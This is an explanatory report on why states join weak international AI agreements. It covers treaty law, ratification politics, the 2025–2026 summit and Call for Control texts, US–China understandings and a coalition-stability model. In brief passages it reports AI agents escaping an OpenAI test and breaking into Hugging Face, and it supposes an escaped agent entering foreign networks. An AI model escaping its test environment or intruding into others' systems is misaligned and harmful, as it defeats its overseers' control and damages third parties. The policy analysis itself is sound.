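# Weak international agreements on AI: why states join them and whether they last

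## What makes an international agreement weak, and how states consent to one

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a joint statement by governments of how they will develop, use or regulate the technology. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first one in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021, and the G7 group of large economies in 2023. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty. Britain, South Korea and France have each hosted AI summits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists most of these efforts and notes that many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

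Critics call international agreements weak for several different reasons. An agreement may create no legal obligation, or it may be binding but require almost nothing. Its wording may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a government has complied, or it may set up no body to check. Governments choose these features separately, so a legally binding text can be weaker in practice than a political statement.

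### From a draft to a binding treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which was concluded in 1969 and took effect in 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Whether a text is a treaty or a mere statement depends on what the governments intended, so even a "declaration" can be a treaty. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that when the text does not settle the point, lawyers look for that intention in the form, the context and the negotiating history. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, made clear that it was not a treaty by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations.

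Negotiators draft a text and then adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting or, at an international conference, of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption fixes the wording but does not commit any government to carry it out. The Council of Europe's AI convention took two years to reach adoption, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, in talks that included the organisation's members, the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States.

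Signature can bind a state outright if the treaty provides for this. If the treaty also requires ratification, signature has a smaller effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty under Article 18 until the treaty enters into force, unless entry into force is unduly delayed.

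This duty does not require a signatory to comply with the treaty before ratifying it, only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The vaguer the treaty, the less the duty restrains a signatory. Suppose ten states sign a treaty that caps the number of very large AI data centres in each state at its current level. A signatory that doubled its number before ratifying would struggle to defend doing so. But if the treaty only requires each party to take "appropriate measures" to promote safe AI, it is hard to think of an act, short of something extreme, that would defeat its purpose.

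Domestic approval comes between signature and ratification and follows each state's own law. Officials check whether national law already meets the treaty's requirements and propose changes where it does not, and in many countries parliament must consent. When North Macedonia signed the AI convention in May 2026, Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reported that the country would next carry out a pre-ratification analysis and align its national law. Approval can take months even when both governments want the treaty. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in May 2002 to cut their nuclear arsenals. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) dates the US Senate's approval to March 2003 and the Russian Duma's to May 2003.

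Ratification is an international act in which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, typically by depositing a document with the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the records. Many treaties also let a state that never signed consent in one step, called accession. Once bound, a state may not cite its domestic law to justify breaking the treaty. A state also cannot disown its consent because officials skipped a procedure required by domestic law, unless the violation was manifest and the rule fundamental.

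A ratified treaty may not yet be binding, because it must first enter into force. It does so on the terms set in its text or, if there are none, once every negotiating state has consented. The AI convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, but other states have no obligations under it unless they consent.

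States adopt a non-binding instrument as a political commitment only. Governments agree on the words and announce them, and no parliament has to vote. The drawback, according to Abbott and colleagues, is that no state can later bring a legal claim against another that ignores the text. It can still complain in moral or political terms. Over time, a non-binding text can also contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding.

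### Reservations and declarations

A state that wants to join a treaty but objects to part of it can try to make a reservation, a statement on signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty rules the reservation out or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states that don't object within twelve months are normally treated as having accepted the reservation.

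A reservation works in both directions. If state A uses one to opt out of a duty to share AI test results, B no longer owes test results to A, while B and C still owe them to each other. Objecting to a reservation has little effect. Unless the objecting state clearly refuses to have the treaty apply between it and the reserving state, the treaty still applies between them, minus the disputed provision to the extent of the reservation. A treaty with many reservations therefore creates different duties for different pairs of members, and the membership list doesn't show which duties each state has accepted.

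A declaration is milder than a reservation because it records only how a state interprets the treaty or will apply it. But the Vienna definition covers a reservation "however phrased or named", so a declaration that reduces a state's duties under the treaty counts as a reservation. Some treaties require declarations. Under the AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or address the risks from companies by "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the entries at Overheid.nl. Because the treaty allows both, neither state needed a reservation, so the other parties have nothing to object to.

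### Obligation, precision, delegation and depth

*The Concept of Legalization*, by Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and three other scholars, sets out the usual way of sorting agreements, which uses three dimensions. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds a state. Precision is how clearly the wording defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret, apply or implement the rules.

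Each dimension can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, with almost no delegation. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise but not binding. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer is binding, but most of its commitments urge states to act only in general terms.

Abbott and colleagues treat obligation as a matter of degree and show how drafters weaken it inside a formal treaty. A clause may require action only in light of national priorities, as in the UN climate convention, or require a party only to "endeavor" to do something. Raustiala argues instead that an agreement is either legally binding or not, and that only its substance and review mechanisms vary by degree. His version is clearer for AI texts. A duty to "endeavor" is still law but is soft because it requires so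 little, which is easier to see when legal status is assessed separately from substance.

Vague wording weakens international agreements more than it weakens national laws. A national court can give a phrase like "due care" a settled meaning over time. Between states, the government that interprets a vague clause is usually the one the clause was meant to restrain. But a precise rule is not always a strict one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. An instruction to "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a limit of 55 would.

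Agreements on subjects other than AI also commonly lack delegation. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security and found that about half had provisions for resolving disputes. The share was under a third for environmental agreements and roughly twice as high for human rights agreements.

None of these dimensions measures how much a government has to change. Abbott and his co-authors left that out on purpose, since a conference declaration and a binding treaty can have identical content. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call it depth and define it as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Because nobody can observe what a state would have done, they suggest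 estimating it from the situation when the agreement was signed, or from the trend in the years before.

Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was binding and numerically exact, but it had almost no depth. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that the protocol measured emission cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions. Other parties had the same baseline year but no such collapse, so the same agreement can be deeper for one state than for another. Raustiala expects powerful states to shape commitments to their liking, and the states with the shallowest commitments to be the most likely to join.

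Two invented clauses on AI testing show how far legal force and depth can separate. The first belongs to a treaty:

> Each Party shall take such measures as it considers appropriate to encourage the testing of AI systems.

The second belongs to a political declaration:

> Participating governments intend to bar companies from releasing a new general-purpose AI model until inspectors from two other participating governments have tested it for ninety days.

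The treaty clause is legally binding but requires nothing. A government that did nothing could say it considered no measures appropriate, and nobody could prove a breach. The declaration creates no legal duty, but a government that followed it would have to admit foreign inspectors and hold back its own companies' products for three months. It is also far more precise and gives outsiders a role. It has no effect until a government acts on it, but a reader who ranked the two by legal form alone would still badly misjudge what each government was willing to agree to.

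### Ratifiable and durable

An agreement is ratifiable if it can win the domestic approval it needs in the states whose membership matters. For rules on training, the computation that produces an AI model, those are the few states where developers build the most capable systems. Ratification by fifty other states would do little to make up for their absence. An agreement is durable if it is still in force, and states still follow it, after a change of government, technology or the balance of power.

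These two qualities can conflict, and Downs and colleagues supply one reason. They model two states whose tariffs would stand at 100 percent without a treaty. Either state can agree to a cut and then cheat, and the other responds by suspending the treaty for *n* periods. In symbols, cheating does not pay when

C − T ≤ (T − N)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here T is a state's payoff per period under the treaty, C its payoff in a period when it alone cheats, and N its payoff per period during a suspension. The discount factor δ, 0.95 in the example, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A two-period suspension can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

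A deep agreement therefore needs a serious threat to enforce it, and a parliament may well be reluctant to expose its own country to that threat. Parliaments approve a shallow agreement more easily, and states tend to comply because they would gain little by breaking it. The model assumes that each state can see when the other cheats, which is optimistic for AI because much of the relevant activity happens inside private data centres.

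Shallow agreements run into trouble later, when circumstances change. The draft decision on the EU's accession to the AI convention, which EU Monitor reproduces, says the EU will implement the convention exclusively through its existing AI Act and other EU law. The convention therefore requires little new from the EU. If a future EU repealed large parts of the AI Act, the convention would begin to require something of it, and nobody will learn how durable the commitment is until that happens.

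Many proposed AI treaties would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues report that such thresholds need regular revision, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, and that some researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. Ordinary treaty amendment is far too slow for that. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it, so each new threshold could require another round of domestic approval.

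Drafters can write a numerical limit into the agreement, but it will become outdated. Vague wording stays applicable for longer but does little to restrain states. Drafters can also let an international body update the limit. This option looks the most durable, but it is probably the hardest to get through a parliament, which would be consenting to limits it has not seen.

### The main AI texts by legal form

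Legal form is the easiest of these features to establish, and it varies little among the main AI texts. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD's recommendation as a political commitment to make best efforts. All OECD members and eight other states have signed it. The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI are also political commitments, because the Assembly has no formal power to legislate for states. So are summit declarations and the understandings between the United States and China.

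| Text | Legal form | How a state consents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | Non-binding recommendation | Adherence by the government |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Non-binding resolution | Vote or consensus in the Assembly |
| AI summit declarations | Non-binding political statement | Endorsement by the government |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty, binding on its parties once in force | Signature, then ratification |
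| US–China arrangements | Non-binding political understanding | Statement by the two governments |

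## Why governments accept or refuse AI agreements

A government that agrees to a text abroad usually also has to get it accepted at home. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At one level, negotiators from different countries bargain over the text. At the other, each negotiator deals with the people at home who can approve or block it, such as legislators, ministries, party leaders and powerful industries. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the texts that would win approval in a country. Negotiators can conclude an agreement only if it falls inside the win-set of every country whose approval it needs.

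A government's win-set is the range of agreements that its domestic approvers, such as parliament, would accept. A larger win-set makes a deal more likely, but a small one can help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by saying parliament would never pass it. Other governments can't easily tell whether this is true. Negotiators also misjudge their own side, sign an agreement, and then fail to win the vote. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. The size of a win-set depends partly on how bad the approvers think having no agreement would be, and for AI that judgement shifted a good deal during 2026.

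### Approval in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

A US president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, which is how the United States usually handles trade deals. Some agreements need no new vote because the president already has the legal authority to carry them out, and these executive agreements still bind the country internationally. The president can also issue a non-binding text without any vote.

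A simple example shows how much the choice of route matters. Suppose senators are numbered from 1 to 100, proposed AI agreements are scored by depth from 1 to 100, and senator *i* accepts any depth up to *i*. Senator 20 would accept a depth of 15 but not 30, and senator 90 would accept both. An agreement of depth *d* wins the votes of senators *d* to 100, which is 101 − *d* votes.

| Route | Votes needed in the Senate | Greatest depth that passes |
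|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 34 |
| Act of Congress | 51 | 50 |
| Executive agreement | None | No Senate limit, but only within the president's existing powers |
| Non-binding text | None | No Senate limit |

At depth 35, the treaty gets 66 votes and fails by one. The act would be much easier to pass by simple majority, but opponents can usually hold up ordinary legislation in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to end debate. That requirement limits the act to a depth of 41, which removes much of its advantage over the treaty. If another country refuses to limit its own AI companies in return for anything shallower than 45, neither route works, and the two governments can only agree on texts that need no vote.

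An executive agreement would probably be of limited use for regulating AI training. Private companies train the leading American models, and a president who promised to restrain them would need an existing law that allowed it. The president would still need that authority under a non-binding text, but nobody could sue if the president broke the promise or the next president dropped it.

A government can sign a treaty and then fail to ratify it, as the United States did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. When President Clinton signed it in 1996, the country had already stopped testing four years earlier, so the treaty required no immediate change. Opponents argued that other states could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they worked. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when approval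 required a two-thirds majority in favour. The treaty still hasn't entered into force, because that requires ratification by the United States and 43 other named states.

Senators' limits aren't fixed, though, and presidents bargain over them. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz found that dovish presidents have to offer senators more than hawkish ones do to get arms control approved. When a president known for distrusting rivals backs a deal with one, a doubtful senator has some reason to think the deal is sound. A dove might have backed almost any deal, so a dove's support is less reassuring and the senator holds out for something in return. Barack Obama won approval for the New START nuclear treaty in 2010 after promising about $85 billion over ten years for the US nuclear weapons complex.

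In the example above, if a hawk's endorsement raised every senator's limit by ten, a treaty of depth 44 would pass. By this reasoning, Donald Trump could get an AI agreement with China through the Senate more easily than most presidents could, if he wanted one. The evidence comes from a fairly small number of nuclear treaties, so it may not apply to AI.

US presidents increasingly avoid a vote in Congress by making non-binding agreements. Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway collected more than 3,000 of these for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) and found that they have become more common and include many of the most consequential recent agreements. Until recently, no law required the executive branch to report them to Congress. The practice is much older than AI agreements, so a non-binding AI agreement doesn't by itself show that a government considers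 AI unimportant.

In China, the Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, ratifies treaties and other important agreements. The Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand, so the bargaining happens among ministries, security agencies and the party leadership rather than in a public vote. In the EU, the Council, which represents the member governments, authorises negotiations and concludes the agreement, in many cases only after the European Parliament consents. If a treaty also covers powers that belong to the member states, each state must normally ratify it too.

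### Summit statements and votes at the United Nations

None of the summit statements on AI needed a legislature's approval, yet some governments still refused them. The February 2025 Paris summit statement called for more coordination of international AI governance and for AI that is inclusive, ethical and safe. On safety, the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the text only mentions the voluntary commitments from two earlier summits. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists China and India among the signatories.

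The United States and Britain both refused to sign the AI summit's declaration, but their objections differed. According to *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025), Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit attacked the EU's approach to regulation and foreign governments that were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American companies. The British prime minister's spokesman said only that Britain could not agree to every part of the declaration. The government also complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

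A year later, in New Delhi, the United States signed a summit declaration alongside China and Britain. The declaration focused on access to AI and its economic benefits, through voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the US delegation and said at the same summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration evidently objected to texts that pointed towards international control, rather than to non-binding AI texts in general.

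The United States has also opposed a body with no power to regulate. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, without a vote, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who assess evidence. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the experts, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

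### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

In September 2026, several governments that don't host the largest AI companies tried to start a stronger agreement. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, justified the effort in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) by arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. He spoke after AI company staff had issued public warnings and after AI agents had escaped an OpenAI test that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

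Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. They arranged it with little more than a round of messages. Støre recalled that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, texted back his agreement within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

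Press counts of the original signatories range from 20 to 22 countries. The official list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister are both on it. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reported that nine more countries joined soon after.

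The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

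Signing the call for global oversight of frontier AI did not commit anyone to carrying it out. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the signatories created no agency, fixed no thresholds and set up no testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch. Trump told the General Assembly that week that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, and Kratsios told the UN that rapid progress in AI did not justify restraining it with new global structures.

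Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the simplest reason for joining. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quoted him as saying AI risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. By late October he was proposing a pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do.

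France then produced its own text. Six governments signed the Paris Call on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publication of results that aren't sensitive. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards, but each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards, so a government with low standards could sign without raising them.

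The Élysée's official version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification in its list of urgent tasks, but the official Canadian version leaves it out. The difference has no legal effect, though it is awkward for the signatories.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, according to Arab48 (2026). None of the three countries was among the six signatories. Japan's prime minister said afterwards that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain preferred to work through the G20 group of major economies, which it will chair in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping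 AI away from bad actors. This was a big shift from Britain's guarded position in Paris, but towards an agreement that Britain would lead.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have mostly dealt with each other directly. Their first formal talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

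In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, and neither side had an obvious reason to want AI to make that decision. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it mainly because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found it uninterested.

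That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Officials began discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. At a summit in Washington in September, he and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits by November. But Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

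The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said both that the understanding covered "any military decisions" and that it covered only major military operations (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a milder account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

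A rule about every military decision would cover the software that picks out incoming missiles, while a rule about major operations might require only that a general approve the start of a campaign. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

### How well the stated reasons fit

Governments choose which reasons they give in public, and Putnam's theory implies that negotiators may exaggerate their difficulties at home. It is therefore useful to check the reasons governments give against what they do.

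Trump's main stated reason is fear of losing the American lead. If that were the only reason, the United States would refuse agreements that slowed its companies and accept those that didn't. The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding both fit this pattern, as does a declaration on AI supply chains that the United States signed with nine partners in November 2026. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the declaration aims to protect sensitive technology and reduce dependence on untrusted suppliers, which helps the United States keep its lead.

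The United States opposed both the Paris statement and the UN's scientific panel, although neither could have slowed American companies. It objected to foreign or international authority over American AI. Its refusal makes most sense if officials expected weak agreements to lead to stronger ones. If so, the Trump administration took the Paris statement more seriously than many critics who dismissed it as empty.

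Another objection to AI agreements is that compliance may be impossible to verify. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, argued that China's compliance could not be checked, unlike Soviet compliance during the Cold War. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This is a strong argument against a deep agreement, because the temptation to cheat grows with depth, as the tariff model of Downs and colleagues shows, and secret training could give a country a decisive advantage. It is a much weaker argument against shallow agreements. China and the United States reached an understanding on human approval of strikes even though nobody can easily check whether a human approved one, presumably because neither army wants software to start a war.

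Trump rejected global schemes outright, which suggests that verification isn't the only obstacle. If it were, the United States might have welcomed the Call's proposal to explore an institution that could enable verification. Sacks could reply that no institution would ever get adequate access to Chinese data centres, and he may be right. If so, better inspection proposals won't change the American position much.

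American and Chinese officials each suspect that an AI agreement could be a trap. If both countries agreed to stop at their present level of AI development, the United States would keep its lead, so Chinese officials have a sensible reason to distrust the idea. American officials would fear that China had agreed to stop but was continuing anyway. They also remember earlier agreements on trade and hacking that Washington later came to see as bad for American companies.

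Events outside the talks add to the suspicion. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, cooperation with China and continued limits on China's purchases of advanced chips. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called this a Cold War playbook. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those chip limits. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that before serious talks, the United States must show that safety rules bind American companies too.

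Governments probably sign many undemanding agreements for the sake of their reputation. By signing the Paris statement, China could appear cooperative while giving up almost nothing, and the United States did not sign. In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, which suggests that it cares about who convenes the discussion. But governments readily set reputation aside when they think something important is at stake. The United States voted against the scientific panel even though only one other state did.

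Exposure to risks from AI built abroad best explains which governments pushed for the Call. Most of its signatories buy advanced AI rather than build it. They would benefit from tests that mostly American and Chinese companies would have to undergo, and they would bear little of the cost. Depending on foreign AI also makes them careful to protect their access to it. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026) reports that the European Commission's president asked for continued access to American models at the G7 summit in June 2026, amid worry over US export controls. The Call's signatories likewise insisted that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access between countries.

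Exposure also explains the timing of the US–China talks better than the other reasons. The two countries were already suspicious rivals in 2024. By 2026, officials in both had seen AI systems that could damage their countries no matter who built them, and having no channel for talks looked more dangerous than before. In Putnam's terms, the win-sets had grown, but only enough to allow a shallow agreement.

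### A modest channel or an empty one

Optimists about the US–China channel expect fairly little from it, which strengthens their case. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and entered Chinese networks, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick, credible message could prevent retaliation, even if the two governments agreed on nothing else about AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave VOA a similar example, in which an accidental AI attack shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence in each other.

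Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained what two governments would need for a working channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Each would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because otherwise it might not know about them. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the job. They would also have to protect sensitive information, since a detailed warning might reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit.

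The sceptics can point out that an announcement settles none of this. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The Geneva talks had collapsed into an argument about export controls, and the Associated Press found in September that little had come of the promise of dialogue made in Beijing four months earlier. A channel is also most useful in a crisis, when a government has the strongest reasons to hide what its own systems have done. For now, the evidence about what exists favours the sceptics. The optimists are right that the remaining work is ordinary administration, and that neither country would have to slow its AI development to do it.

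Critics of the wider calls worry about delay. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against AI risks, welcomed the leaders' appeals. But he also asked every country, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), to license AI companies and bar from its market those that fail basic safety requirements. A government can do these things while it negotiates, so delay is a serious objection only if ministers use the talks as a reason to wait. Spielkamp's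 point is strongest against the EU, because its Commission president signed the Call and it already has an AI law to enforce.

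## Whether weaker text brings in more states

Drafters often soften a text so that more governments will accept it. The AI summits suggest this can work, since the United States refused the Paris statement and signed a milder one in New Delhi a year later. But a softer text requires less of the states that would have joined anyway, so the treaty may gain members and still achieve less. Political scientists call this the trade-off between depth and participation. Most of the theory and evidence comes from environmental treaties. These pose a similar problem, in that every state benefits when any state pollutes less, but each would rather leave the cuts to others.

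No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so it lasts only if its members do better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled such treaties and found that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. Finus and Maus, in *Modesty may pay!*, modelled treaties whose members aim for less than the best they could do together. They found that modest targets can attract enough extra members to make a treaty more effective overall, though never as effective as full cooperation.

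### A worked example

Suppose *N* equal states each decide how far to restrain their AI developers. Each unit of restraint by any state is worth *b* to every state, because it reduces a danger they share. A state that restrains its developers by *d* units loses c·d²/2, so it loses more from each additional unit than from the one before.

A state acting alone counts only its own benefit. At a restraint level of *d*, it gains *b* and loses c·d from another unit of restraint, so it stops at d = b/c. If *k* states form a coalition, a unit of restraint by one member benefits all *k* of them, so together they do best if each restrains itself by k·b/c. They can also agree on a share *a* of that level, or a·k·b/c each, where a = 1 is full ambition and a smaller *a* is a more modest treaty.

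The arithmetic is easier if restraint is measured in units of b/c and each unit is worth 1 to every state. A state then gives up d²/2 to supply *d* units. A state outside the coalition supplies one unit, and a member supplies ak units.

If a member stays, the coalition supplies ak² units in total and the outsiders supply one each. The member's payoff is

ak² + (N − k) − (ak)²/2

If it leaves, it drops to one unit. The remaining members drop to a(k − 1) each, because a smaller coalition has fewer members to benefit. The leaver's payoff is

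a(k − 1)² + (N − k + 1) − 1/2

Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives a(2k − 1) − 1/2 − (ak)²/2. The member has no reason to leave as long as this is zero or more. Multiplying by −2 turns the inequality around:

(ak)² − 4ak + 2a + 1 ≤ 0

At full ambition, the stability condition becomes (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so the largest stable coalition has three members. In a world of 20 states, a member of a four-state coalition would get 24 by staying and 25.5 by leaving.

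| Share of the joint best level (*a*) | Largest stable coalition | Restraint per member | Total restraint by 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | None | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 3.5 | 55 |
| 0.18 | 20 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

Lowering the share increases total restraint here only until all 20 states have joined. After that, a lower share can't attract anyone else, so total restraint falls. Even the best result in the table, 72, is far below the 400 that the states would supply if they all did what was jointly best.

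Each member of the 14-state treaty restrains itself slightly more than each member of the ambitious three-state treaty. The 14-state treaty's target is modest only compared with what 14 states could usefully do together. The model therefore doesn't support attracting members with a treaty that requires nothing extra of them. If all 20 states joined a treaty that required one unit of restraint each, total restraint would stay at 20, the same as without a treaty.

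Small concessions may also achieve nothing. In an earlier version of the same model, Finus (2004, *Modesty Pays*) considered three states that already have a fully ambitious treaty. Outsiders enjoy its benefits for free, so they have little reason to join a slightly weaker one. They join only when the share has fallen to about 0.65, and the coalition then grows from three to five.

The coalition holds together because the remaining members relax their own restraint when one leaves. If they didn't, any member would gain by leaving a treaty that required more than one unit. Voters may not support this threat. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for limiting fossil fuels only if other countries did the same. People were much more willing to support economic sanctions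 against polluters. Sanctions could replace the threat in the model, but only if somebody were willing to impose them.

### Where the model fails for AI

The model assumes equal states, so it makes no difference which 14 join, but AI capability is concentrated in a few countries. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, put the combined share of the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India at over 75 percent of global investment in AI development. A treaty on training without these six countries could have well over a hundred members and restrain almost nobody.

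The concentration of advanced AI in a few states also weakens the case for soft wording. In the model, three states can sustain a fully ambitious treaty, so if only three states could train the most advanced systems, and they were otherwise equal, they could agree on full restraint without weakening the text. But the United States wants to keep a lead that China wants to close, so the same limit burdens them unequally. How much a state loses by holding back also depends on whether its rival holds back, while in the model it depends only on the state's own restraint.

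The model also assumes that units of restraint add up. If six of the 20 states stay out, the other states lose only what those six would have contributed. This is reasonable for carbon dioxide but less so for an AI system that could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, because one careless state might cause the disaster that all the others had restrained themselves to prevent. In the extreme case, the world is only as safe as its least restrained developer, so a treaty with 14 careful members out of 20 achieves nothing.

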